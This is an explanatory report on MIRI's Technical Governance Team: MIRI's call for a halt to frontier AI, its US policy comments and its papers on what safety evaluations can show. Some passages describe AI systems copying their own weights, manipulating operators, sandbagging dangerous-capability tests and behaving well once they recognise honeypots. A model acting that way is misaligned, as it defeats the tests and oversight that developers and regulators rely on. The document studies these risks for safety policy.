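# MIRI's Technical Governance Team and the call for an international halt to AI development

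## MIRI's demand for a halt and the team it founded in 2024

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, best known for arguing that AI far more capable than people would probably wipe them out. It wants governments to agree on and enforce an international halt to advancing frontier AI, while people keep using the safe systems they already have. Frontier AI means the most capable general systems at a given time, and the work that advances them. MIRI wants the halt to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that substantially surpasses humans in all strategically relevant activities, at least until somebody knows how to build it safely.

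Since February 2024 MIRI has also had a Technical Governance Team (TGT), a small group that researches technical questions bearing on AI policy. The team has commented on draft federal guidance, written about what safety tests can establish, and studied how one government might check what another does with its AI chips. The connection between this work and MIRI's call for a halt is not obvious. The work might be preparation for a halt, or a fallback in case there is no halt, or the researchers may read the politics differently from MIRI's leaders. Judging between these explanations requires knowing how MIRI came to demand a halt and what it asked the new team to do.

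### From alignment research to a shutdown

MIRI originally aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, on the assumption that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. He came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what its makers want. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes this history and the later shifts to community-building in about 2006, theoretical work on how agents reason and decide in 2013, and a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017.

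The 2017 programme looked for a way to build powerful AI without the usual kind of machine learning, in which an automatic procedure adjusts a huge set of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody can tell from the numbers why it does. Nate Soares, then executive director, reported in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the effort had "largely failed" and that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep their main efforts there. Soares could not tell whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the domain or the underlying theory. They gave up partly because the work was moving too slowly for how soon they thought general AI might arrive. MIRI's research leaders were also pessimistic about most of the other groups' alignment proposals they had seen, which helps explain why MIRI did not join one of those efforts.

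The public turn came on March 29, 2023, when TIME published Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. An open letter had just asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought six months was better than nothing but refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big computing clusters and track every AI chip sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as training methods grew more efficient. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, the members should be willing to destroy it from the air, even at some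 risk of nuclear war.

Some readers took that last point as a call for nuclear strikes, which Yudkowsky denied in an addendum two days later. He also admitted there that he did not expect governments to adopt the policy. He saw it as a last resort, conceivable only because a coalition of nuclear powers might enforce it without every other country signing. The best-known version of the demand is therefore a claim about what survival would take, which Yudkowsky kept separate from any forecast of what politicians would accept. A MIRI researcher who thinks a halt improbable agrees with him on this point, so that opinion alone doesn't show a split between MIRI's leaders and its researchers.

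The reaction surprised MIRI's staff. The article was the most-read page on TIME's website for a week, prominent scientists began to speak publicly about extinction, and policymakers listened. GPT-4 was also more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, which made them think dangerous AI might need few further discoveries. MIRI became less hopeful about a technical solution and a little more hopeful about governments.

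In December 2023 Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive that autumn, took part in a US Senate forum on AI risk. In the *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he asked the United States to lead a coalition of countries that would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor allow anyone else to build it until there was a scientific consensus that it was safe. He also proposed lesser measures as interim steps toward this goal. Companies would test their systems for dangerous capabilities and report the results to a government institute. The US government would keep a registry of advanced chips with their location, ownership and use, and would enforce its export controls better. Congress would fund research into ways of verifying whether a cluster is doing AI development. MIRI's leadership had therefore proposed both safety tests and verification,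 which the TGT later worked on, before the team existed.

MIRI's January 2024 strategy update set out three objectives. The first was to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until human understanding of it has changed drastically. The second was to explain MIRI's view of the danger to a broad audience, mainly to support the policy objective. The last objective, research, covered some continuing alignment work and studies that would help with the other two. Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. MIRI does not want a permanent ban. It would be an enormous tragedy, according to a footnote, if humanity never developed ASI.

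Where the political will for a moratorium is missing, MIRI's fallback is to aim for an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development worldwide. Governments could put these in place now and use them later, or never. To support this, a government would only have to agree that it might one day want to stop. This fallback helps explain much of the TGT's work.

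### Why MIRI does not open with a compromise

MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy*, published in May 2024, states the objective of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI believes that nothing less will prevent catastrophe. Several people had advised it to begin by asking for less, and MIRI explained in the document why it rejected that advice.

Politicians build coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI expects that process to turn a bill meant to keep humanity alive into an ineffective compromise. Partial laws are useful for most policies, but a law that only reduces the number of developers may be worth very little if a single superintelligence built anywhere is enough to kill everyone. MIRI concludes that governments will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if policymakers themselves understand the danger, and that they cannot gain that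 understanding from a softened message. It adds that plenty of organisations already do pragmatic coalition-building and that many of their staff privately agree with MIRI, but candid advocacy was missing. MIRI accepts that speaking candidly may bring it fewer invitations in the short term.

This argument depends on the premise that alignment will not arrive in time, which many people reject. One commenter on the strategy put the chance of extinction below 20% and objected that MIRI asks for the closure of a whole field based on analogies and informal arguments, without predictions that anyone could check beforehand. Also, even if watered-down laws cannot prevent ASI, it does not follow that they make a later halt harder to get. A modest reporting rule could use up the political appetite for action, or it could create the office and records that a halt would need. In his Senate statement,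 Bourgon plainly assumes that it can do the latter.

The communications strategy does not really contradict the Senate statement, because it too contains a smaller request. MIRI asks governments and AI companies to install the off switch while it tries to persuade governments to shut everything down. MIRI refuses to understate the danger in order to seem reasonable, but it can still ask for a limited measure if it says openly that the measure falls short. Its team can therefore write detailed comments on rules that MIRI's own leaders consider inadequate.

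### The team and its mission

Lisa Thiergart founded the TGT in February 2024, having joined MIRI as research manager the summer before. Thiergart had studied computer science and machine learning for robotics and had helped pioneer activation steering, a technique for changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals. In a footnote to the January strategy update, Thiergart disagreed with the decision to rank policy and communications above research. Thiergart thought research was MIRI's comparative strength over the medium and long term, and that it should go into things like safety standards. In Thiergart's view, MIRI should address regulators, scientific advisers to government and decision-makers at AI companies, and make fewer philosophical arguments in public. Thiergart expected more from influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial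 regulation within one to three years.

A month before starting the governance team, its founder already had less hope for near-term regulation than the strategy expressed. But the disagreement is about where to put effort, and the footnote contains no objection to the aim of a halt.

The team had two people at its launch. Harlan Stewart announced it in the first MIRI newsletter since July 2022 and gave a target of five to eight people by the end of the year. The second member was Peter Barnett, a physicist by training who had published on quantum optics, moved into AI safety and joined MIRI in December 2022 to work on alignment. MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced two more researchers, Aaron Scher and Joe Collman. Scher had studied psychology and then worked on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Collman had worked on using debates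 between AI systems as a safety method. Another early researcher, David Abecassis, had been lead designer of the strategy video game Teamfight Tactics before studying US–China competition under Thiergart's mentorship, according to MIRI's team page, which now lists Thiergart as the former research lead. Most of the group came from technical AI safety, which shows in their choice of problems, and none was a career diplomat or arms-control inspector.

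Stewart announced that the team's first mission was to research and design technical aspects of regulation and policy "which could lead to safe AI", with attention to proposals that would still work as AI approached and passed human ability. Its immediate tasks included investigating the limits of Responsible Scaling Policies, the voluntary rules under which companies such as Anthropic tie stronger safeguards to more capable models, and looking for amendments or alternatives. The team would also answer requests for comment from bodies like the US standards agency NIST, the EU and the UN, and advise policymakers. Stewart's description of the team's work does not mention a halt, although the same newsletter reports MIRI's hope for intergovernmental agreements to put the brakes on AI development.

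Later wording is broader and more international. By the time of its 2024 policy comments, the team had its own page, MIRI's *Technical Governance Team*, which listed four goals: international coordination, security standards for frontier developers, "development safeguards" and better regulation. Development safeguards are another term for the off switch, meant to ensure that dangerous development could stop "if there was broad international agreement on the need for this". The team thus commits itself to making a shutdown possible and leaves the decision to governments. The same four goals were on the team's site in November 2026, where MIRI adds that the team does not focus on advocacy, informing the public or alignment research.

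MIRI's main website ties the team more closely to the demand for a halt. On its *Research* page, MIRI describes its current focus as attempting to halt the development of increasingly general AI models, and presents technical governance research as work on questions that bear on that goal. In its September 2025 advertisement for a *Technical Governance Researcher*, MIRI sought people willing to work toward its goals, which it described as the world's need to build an off switch. Its 2026 advertisement for a *Manager (Technical Governance Team)* repeated the condition and put plans for international coordination first among the team's work and comments on regulations last. The manager would also review papers before publication for consistency with MIRI's broader goals.

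The shift has been slightly uneven. In a 2026 notice for a policy adviser in Washington, MIRI began its list with policies that make unsafe AI less likely "while preserving the ability to create safe AI", a phrase that many ordinary regulators could endorse. MIRI also expected applicants to know the worldview of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Compute, evaluations and verification

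A few technical ideas recur throughout the team's work. Compute is the computing power that people use to train or run AI, and the chips that supply it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as one multiplication, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. The standard estimate is

$$C = N \times P \times u \times t$$

where $C$ is the total in FLOP, $N$ the number of chips, $P$ the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, $u$ the utilisation (the fraction of that peak the chips actually reach, since they spend part of their time waiting for data) and $t$ the length of the run in seconds. Take 10,000 chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, about the rating of an Nvidia H100, at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or roughly $7.8 \times 10^6$ seconds. The result is about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

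The factors trade off against one another. A thousand such chips reach the same total in 900 days, so a limit on cluster size slows a determined developer but does not stop it. Rules therefore often count the total as well. A training threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer must report a run, submit it to monitoring, or not do it at all. The draft international agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 centres on such limits.

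Governments could in principle enforce such limits because the chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. Bourgon called computing power the main ingredient of AI progress that is difficult to obtain. But a threshold limits the computation used to build a system, which is only an indirect measure of the system's dangerous abilities. As researchers find more efficient methods, the same ability takes fewer FLOP, so a fixed threshold permits increasingly capable systems. Yudkowsky's proposal to lower the ceiling over time addresses this problem, but it implies an authority that keeps revising the limit, and someone would have to decide what evidence justifies each revision.

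An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A tester might give a model a hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt or better tools might have helped it succeed.

The team uses "verification" to mean checking that a party to an agreement keeps to it, without relying on its word. Suppose two rival states promise not to train above a threshold. Each needs to know how many chips the other has, and whether a data centre that supposedly answers users' questions is secretly training a new model. In the formula, $N$ and $P$ describe the hardware, and an inspector could hope to establish them by counting. Utilisation and time depend on what the chips have been doing, which is harder to see from outside. A developer can complicate even the counting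 through distributed training, which spreads one run over many separate sites.

### Three explanations

There are at least three possible explanations for why MIRI demands a shutdown of frontier AI yet runs a research programme about thresholds and tests.

Perhaps the team's research develops what a halt would require. No government can enforce a ceiling on training if it cannot locate the chips, and none will sign an agreement that its rivals can break undetected. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the team's research agenda, favours building the off switch first, leading to a halt later. If this explanation is right, the team would choose topics based on the requirements of a halt, and its work would grow more concrete over time, moving from whether an agreement is desirable to how an inspector would do the job. The team would value a domestic rule mainly for the records, powers or expertise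 it leaves behind, and would have little interest in making continued frontier development somewhat safer, except where that gains time.

The research may instead be a hedge. MIRI's leaders have said repeatedly that they do not expect to succeed, so they might want some of their work to be useful even if AI development is never halted. The documents would then contain advice that helps without a treaty, such as better security at AI companies, stronger testing, or pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development or setting conditions on it without stopping it. They would also include plans for what to do if talks fail, and the measures they propose would not depend on one another. This explanation is in some tension with the leadership's own beliefs. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" without an international government effort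 to suspend frontier research. On that view, a hedge can cover only a small part of the loss, so a large investment in hedging would need its own explanation.

The remaining possibility is that the authors disagree with MIRI's leaders about which policies are feasible. They may think governments will accept only limited measures, or that a less drastic policy could be enough. The signs would be estimates of risk or political prospects that differ from the leaders', and proposals that drop the harshest parts of the 2023 programme as infeasible. Thiergart's footnote is an early example of a different political forecast. A disagreement about what would be sufficient is more fundamental than one about what is likely, but the two can be hard to tell apart in writing because both produce modest recommendations.

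Much of the evidence fits more than one explanation. A chip registry is groundwork for a halt but also a sensible precaution without one, so an author's stated reasons for proposing it are better evidence than the proposal itself. More than one explanation can also be true, since one may apply to a comment to a federal agency and another to a treaty text, and colleagues may sign the same paper for different reasons. The team's official publications are unlikely to show open dissent, because MIRI hires people who already support the off switch and checks their papers for consistency with its goals. Those papers would show agreement whether or not the staff privately agreed, so statements that researchers sign in their own names are better evidence of their private views.

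## Advice on American rules and bills, 2024–2025

The team's first publications were letters to the US government. MIRI lists eight formal policy comments between March 2024 and May 2025, and the team followed them with a blog post about a Senate bill in November 2025. Most of the 2024 letters responded to consultations that resulted from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Barnett and Thiergart are the named contacts on all of the 2024 letters except the first.

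The team did not ask Washington to stop frontier AI development in any of its 2024 letters. An agency that asks how to buy software safely will probably ignore an answer about treaties, so the team may have kept to the question. Or it may have thought that smaller measures were worth having, which would tell us more about its view of good policy. The table shows where a halt, an international agreement or verification comes up.

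| Date | Subject | Halt or pause | International agreement | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Open model weights (NTIA) | No | No | No |
| April 2024 | Federal procurement (OMB) | No | No | No |
| May 2024 | Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework | No | Coordination "essential" | No |
| June 2024 | Generative AI risks (NIST) | Safety case before development continues | No | No |
| September 2024 | Misuse guidance (NIST) | Companies' own commitments to halt | No | No |
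| October 2024 | Reporting rule (BIS) | Ability to "prevent or halt" dangerous development | No | No |
| March 2025 | AI Action Plan | Not in MIRI's summary | Coordination with China | Research into it |
| May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | "Coordinated pause" | Only through the pause | Not in MIRI's summary |
| November 2025 | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Yes | Yes |

### Open weights and federal purchasing

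A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on the benefits and risks of models whose weights are public, and on "appropriate policy and regulatory approaches" to them.

MIRI (2024) answered that developers should release weights only if they can be confident that the release will not cause significant harm. Nobody can recall weights once they are out, and users can cheaply remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Developers also can't be sure their tests have found everything a model can do. MIRI did not think the models of the time were capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It counted outside researchers' need to study them as a reason to keep current models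 open, and said it mainly wanted to set a good precedent for later ones.

NTIA also asked whether the executive order's threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would remain useful. MIRI thought it adequate for the moment but cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. If a model takes $C_0$ FLOP today, an equally able one would take

$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/8}$$

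after $t$ months. Starting from $10^{26}$, that is $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ after two years, so a developer could match the regulated model with an eighth of the threshold. MIRI therefore wanted the regulator to be able to change the number quickly and to set it by forecasts of the technology. It made the same request for adjustable thresholds in its letters to the senators and to BIS. Eight months may have been far too slow. That rate makes a given ability a little under three times cheaper each year, whereas an analysis that MIRI posted on the team's blog in December 2025 put the figure at perhaps 60 times.

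NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, which followed 332 public comments, found the evidence "not sufficient" to conclude that restrictions on open models were warranted (quoted in TechFreedom, 2024). NTIA chose to monitor these models and keep restrictions as a later option. Its disagreement with MIRI is mostly about the burden of proof. MIRI wanted developers to show that a release was safe, while NTIA wanted evidence of danger before it would restrict anything.

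The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, asked how to buy AI responsibly and limited responses to eight pages, according to JD Supra's *A Call for Public Input on AI Procurement*. In its eight-page response, MIRI (2024) wanted agencies and vendors to explain how any system trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP could cause large-scale harm, why their tests measured the relevant abilities, and how they knew the tests had brought out nearly everything the system could do. MIRI said agencies should not use a system without adequate answers, which might not be possible with current methods. It also wanted the rule to cover national security systems, which OMB had exempted from its guidance on agencies' use of AI, as Mondaq's *OMB Issues Memo to Guide Agency Use of AI* reports.

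MIRI went well beyond procurement when it wrote that "similar restrictions should also be applied to private AI companies", a subject OMB had not asked about. Taken literally, this would stop companies from using their most powerful models until somebody invents better tests. That is a drastic policy to put in one line of a letter about purchasing, and MIRI did not argue for it or spell out what it would mean. OMB issued procurement guidance that autumn, and the Trump administration replaced it in April 2025.

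### A Senate framework and two NIST documents

In May 2024 the team wrote to Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King, who had published a framework for legislation on extreme risks from the misuse of AI. MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" and asked mainly that it also cover harm from the systems themselves, even when their users mean well. For example, a model might copy its own weights to a less secure place or manipulate the people operating it. Either could happen during training or internal testing, so MIRI wanted evaluations at those stages as well as before release. It also wanted outside auditors and warned that incentives favour weak implementation, which provides "an illusion of safety". It hoped to avoid "an unnecessary burden on developers or users".

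MIRI referred the senators to Bourgon's 2023 Senate statement for an account of the danger but left out the statement's main request, a US-led coalition against building smarter-than-human AI. That request would probably have suited the letter, because the senators were considering legislation and had themselves stressed international coordination. MIRI may have omitted it out of tact, or because it believed an early bill should be modest. MIRI's communications strategy, published the same month, allowed it to back limited measures if it was open about their falling short. MIRI only partly met that standard, since it called the framework a first step but did not tell the senators in the letter where it wanted the steps to lead. The senators introduced a bill based on the framework in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

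NIST's draft profile of generative AI, which was voluntary guidance, listed twelve categories of risk. In *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), MIRI's team proposed adding misalignment, for systems whose objectives or behaviour conflict with what people intend. NIST had put misaligned goals under "Human-AI Configuration", alongside problems like users relying on a system too much. The team objected that a system can pursue the wrong goal without any mistake by its user. It also suggested that developers of a system capable of large-scale harm should have to make a positive case for safety before continuing to develop it. The final profile, released in July 2024, kept twelve categories and did not add misalignment.

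The requirement for a safety case is demanding, because a developer who could not make one would have to stop, and MIRI's leaders believe nobody knows how to make one for superintelligence. But NIST could only recommend the requirement, and it would have applied to each company separately.

NIST's other document, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), was a draft guide to preventing malicious use. MIRI (2024) found much of its advice "straightforwardly useful" but asked for less optimistic language about what tests can establish. It wanted qualified outsiders to set or approve the level of acceptable risk, preferably as a number. Its example was a promise not to deploy a model in a way that carries more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing over 1,000 people. MIRI conceded that nobody has a good way to tell whether a model exceeds such a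 limit, so for the worst risks it wanted an independently assessed safety case instead. It also asked companies to write down "red lines", meaning firm commitments to halt development or limit deployment if tests showed certain abilities. According to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a news report that was later updated, NIST published a second draft in January 2025 and the guide remained voluntary.

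The letter's tone differs sharply from that of a briefing from the same month, in which MIRI (2024) described superintelligence as "an imminent risk of human extinction" and said it would be uncomfortable ruling out its arrival within a year or two. In the letter, MIRI introduced itself to NIST as an organisation concerned with the "long-term implications of AI development". NIST had limited the guide to misuse, which justifies saying little about extinction but hardly justifies describing a danger that might be a year away as long-term. MIRI probably softened its language for the audience, which fits poorly with its policy of candour.

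### Reporting on training runs and computing clusters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, proposed that developers of the most powerful models and owners of large computing clusters report to it every quarter on their plans for the next six months. MIRI (2024) supported the rule in October 2024 and suggested ways to tighten it. One was that a company that decided on an unplanned training run above the reporting threshold should tell BIS promptly, perhaps within a week, because otherwise it could file its quarterly report and start a risky run the next day.

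MIRI also wanted a new reporting category for the clusters themselves. Owners would report each cluster's location, the types and numbers of its chips, how the chips are connected, how much power the cluster uses, and how much of its work is training. They would also identify large customers, including some below the reporting threshold, since a customer might split up a job to avoid notice. Inspectors under an international agreement would want nearly the same information.

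In its remaining questions, MIRI asked BIS to find out how each operator would turn off a cluster, who could give the order, and whether AI developers had rehearsed their own shutdown procedures. It cited a fire at a French data centre where cutting the electricity took three hours because there was no universal cut-off. MIRI saw "a clear need to be able to shut down computing clusters", both in emergencies and to prevent critically dangerous AI development. Near the start of the letter, it also wrote that the information may be crucial for being able to "prevent or halt dangerous AI development".

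This is the best evidence from 2024 that the team was choosing its requests with a halt in mind, because the measures resemble a small, domestic off switch. But MIRI listed its primary reasons for supporting the rule as preparedness for rapid advances and a clearer picture of current technology, and did not mention an eventual halt among them. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025.

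### Export controls and coordination with China

In February 2025, the new administration asked the public what to include in its AI Action Plan. In the summary published as MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, MIRI said that AI poses existential risks and recommended more expertise and capacity in government, limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and coordination with China. MIRI's list of the team's work also includes export controls and research into verification. The summary also includes maintaining American technological leadership, an odd aim for an organisation that wants an international halt to AI development. MIRI stressed that the recommendations would improve American AI governance "regardless of one's assessment of extinction risk". MIRI states more plainly here than in any other submission that these measures are worth adopting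 even without a halt.

The format cannot explain why this summary omits a moratorium, since the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, put a moratorium on systems that might escape human control at the top of its proposals in the same consultation. Its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) also include an "off-switch", but unlike MIRI's, it would be installed in each advanced AI system.

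The administration's plan, published in July 2025, promoted exports of American AI (CNAS, 2025) and treated deregulation as a condition of innovation. Some of its recommendations would still be useful to someone preparing an international agreement. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank, welcomed those on monitoring foreign frontier projects and using location checks on chips to strengthen export controls. However, the government wanted these measures to help it compete, and the plan is not evidence that MIRI's advice had any effect.

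The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights worldwide. It limited the chips that some 150 "middle-tier" countries could buy, according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025). MIRI's team generally supported the approach in its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), both for American security and as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. The team suggested changes to the compute allocations and the definition of controlled models, and urged more attention to algorithmic progress, uses of compute other than initial training, and the security of weights. It also discussed the role of a "coordinated pause on dangerous AI development", an idea absent from the 2024 letters.

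Someone's support for export controls is, by itself, weak evidence of their view of a halt. Anthropic, a frontier developer, also backed the controls, arguing in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) that the United States needs to keep its lead in computing power. Controls would help a halt by leaving fewer chips in unknown hands. But Brookings expects the rule to push other countries into building computing industries without American chips. That objection is more serious for a halt, because there would then be more suppliers to track under an agreement.

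On May 13, 2025, the day before MIRI's submission, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. This probably explains why MIRI presented its comments as advice on export policy in general.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers of advanced systems would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including proposals for licensing and for continuous monitoring of AI hardware. The programme would also draw up options, up to nationalisation, in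 case superintelligence seemed likely. But under the bill, a developer that cooperated could still release a system that tested badly.

A member of the team reviewed the bill that November in MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post that expresses only its author's views. The author wrote that "overall, it looks great to me", but had two main requests. First, the permanent plan should explain how the United States could be confident that nobody abroad was building superintelligence, most likely through verifiable international agreements. Second, developers should disclose their systems before training them or using them internally, because superintelligence would be dangerous even if its maker never released it.

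On the second point, the bill is a little stronger than the post suggests. It can cover a developer who takes steps to start a training run, and the developer must supply information on request even before releasing a model. However, the bill does not require developers to report a run unless asked, so officials would have to know what to ask for.

The post also offers the clearest evidence of why the team's requests were modest. No agency had set a question, so the author could have dismissed the bill as inadequate. Instead the author admitted that it "does not, by itself, prevent the premature development of artificial superintelligence" but praised it for laying "essential foundations". These include technical capacity to assess AI, a precedent for imposing costs on developers, and institutions that would make the United States more credible in international negotiations. The format of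 a consultation can explain why the team wrote about procurement in one month and misuse in another, but not why the author praised this bill. At least this author thought a limited law was worth passing, largely because governments could build on it.

That reasoning is much more explicit than anything in the 2024 letters, where the team usually cited preparedness as the benefit and mentioned international coordination only in one sentence to the senators. The BIS letter suggests that the team was already interested in stopping AI development. By 2025 it was connecting domestic measures to agreements with other countries, although the word "halt" doesn't appear even in the November post. None of the submissions contains an estimate of whether governments would accept a halt, so they offer little support for the idea that the staff thought MIRI's main demand was infeasible.

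The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, still showed no further action in June 2026. MIRI lists no policy comment by the team after the November post. The team published its own draft of an international agreement eleven days after that post.

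## What safety evaluations can and cannot show

In several of its 2024 letters, especially its comments to NIST on misuse, the team warned officials not to read too much into safety tests. Barnett and Thiergart gave the reasons in two papers that year. The September paper, *Declare and Justify*, lists what must be true before a test result supports a claim of safety, and proposes that regulators make developers defend each item. The December paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, goes further and argues that testers cannot close some gaps in what tests can show, however hard they work.

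Barnett and Thiergart criticize the AI industry's main safety method. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a policy of testing for dangerous abilities and taking precautions, or stopping, if a test found one. If their criticism is right, such tests can show a company that it should stop, but not that it is safe to continue.

### The assumptions behind a test

To find out whether an existing model is dangerous, a developer lists the ways it could cause harm. The developer then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the harmful acts, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer withholds it or stops training until the risk is dealt with. If the model fails, the developer infers that the model is probably safe.

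Developers can't test models that don't exist yet, so they check current models for precursor capabilities, which are lesser skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. For example, the ability to write simple programs might be a precursor to the ability to hide a back door in complicated code. When a current model shows the precursor, the developer stops until it has put precautions in place.

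Barnett and Thiergart found three assumptions in the procedure for existing models and seven in the procedure for future ones. They judged each assumption separately and usually distinguished misuse by people from harm by an AI system acting on its own.

| Models | Assumption | Can a developer justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | Evaluators have considered every way the model could cause harm | Perhaps for misuse; much harder for autonomous systems |
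| Existing | A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous task | Potentially for misuse; unclear how for autonomous systems |
| Existing | Evaluators have brought out the model's full ability | Perhaps for misuse, given better access than attackers have; unclear how for autonomous systems |
| Future | Evaluators have considered every way the next models could cause harm | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for autonomous systems |
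| Future | The proxy tasks measure the precursors | As for existing models |
| Future | The dangerous ability cannot arise without the precursor | Not rigorously at present |
| Future | Evaluators have brought out the precursors fully | As for existing models |
| Future | The gap between precursor and danger is wide enough to catch | No |
| Future | Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, if developers must report it honestly |
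| Future | Forecasts from the tests are accurate | Not yet, since forecasters have no track record |

Under their proposal, a developer that uses evaluations to argue that its system is safe would publish its assumptions and its reasons for believing them, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Outside experts would review them. Development would stop if the tests revealed too much danger, if the developer offered no justifications, or if the reviewers found them inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

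That is a severe standard for a long list. If a developer relied on all ten assumptions, each had a 95% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all of them held would be

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

To be 99% sure of the whole list, the developer would need to be about 99.9% sure of each assumption. This arithmetic is only a rough guide because the real assumptions overlap. A false assumption removes a reason for thinking the model safe, but it does not make the model dangerous. Much of the later disagreement is about what a developer should do when it has lost such a reason.

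### A model that failed and had the ability

The December paper begins by explaining that success on a test sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but a model that fails may still be capable of the task.

One can put this as an inequality. Let $s(m)$ be the score a model gets when evaluators use method $m$, and let $A$ be the best score that any method could get out of it. Then

$$\max_{m \,\in\, \text{methods tried}} s(m) \;\le\; A$$

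Evaluators know the left side. Repeating the test gives them a more exact value for the methods they tried but gives no information about methods they did not try, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to tell how far the left side is from $A$.

Their best example concerns buffer overflows, which are programming errors that let data spill past the memory set aside for it. An attacker can sometimes use them to take over a machine. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities. In Project Naptime, researchers then gave the same model new scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With the new scaffolding, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

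A regulator who took the first score as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of twenty, and better statistics would not have prevented the error. If a model solves five of a hundred problems, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2% to 11%. That interval accounts for chance in which problems were on the test, but not for the possibility that somebody will write better scaffolding.

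Barnett and Thiergart made an exception for misuse, where evaluators need to find only what attackers could find, rather than everything a model can do. A developer can give evaluators advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. An attacker who stole the weights would have the same advantages, so this approach depends on keeping the weights secret. It probably also works better against amateurs than against a state with its own specialists. Barnett and Thiergart thought such testing was possible in principle but that the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of it.

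### Warnings that may come too late

Forecasting adds a problem of timing. Suppose a precursor appears when a developer has put effective compute $C_p$ into its models, and the dangerous ability appears at $C_d$. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation. If the developer tests each time this quantity has grown by a factor $r$, the precursor may appear just after one test, and the next test comes at $rC_p$. The developer can be sure of a warning only if

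$$r < \frac{C_d}{C_p}$$

For example, a developer that tests at every fourfold increase could miss an ability that appears at three times the precursor's level. Testing more often helps, but nobody can measure $C_d$ before the dangerous ability exists, so nobody knows how often is enough. If both abilities have a common cause, they may appear together, in which case the ratio is one and no testing schedule works. A new training method or better scaffolding could also take a model from the precursor to the dangerous ability without a larger training run.

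If a model turns out to have unexpected capabilities that people could misuse, the developer can still catch them by testing the finished model before release. Barnett and Thiergart think testing then may be too late for a misaligned system, which could do serious damage during training or while the company is using it internally.

A misaligned system could also distort the results by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly when it recognises a test of a dangerous skill. Some researchers have suggested training the model on the tested skill so that it reveals what it can do. The paper accepts that this might work for known kinds of software flaw, where people can supply examples, but not for attacks that no human has thought of. Another method is the honeypot, a situation in which the model seems able to misbehave unobserved. Misbehaviour there is important evidence, but good behaviour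 is much weaker evidence because the model may have realised it was being tested.

### Five recommendations

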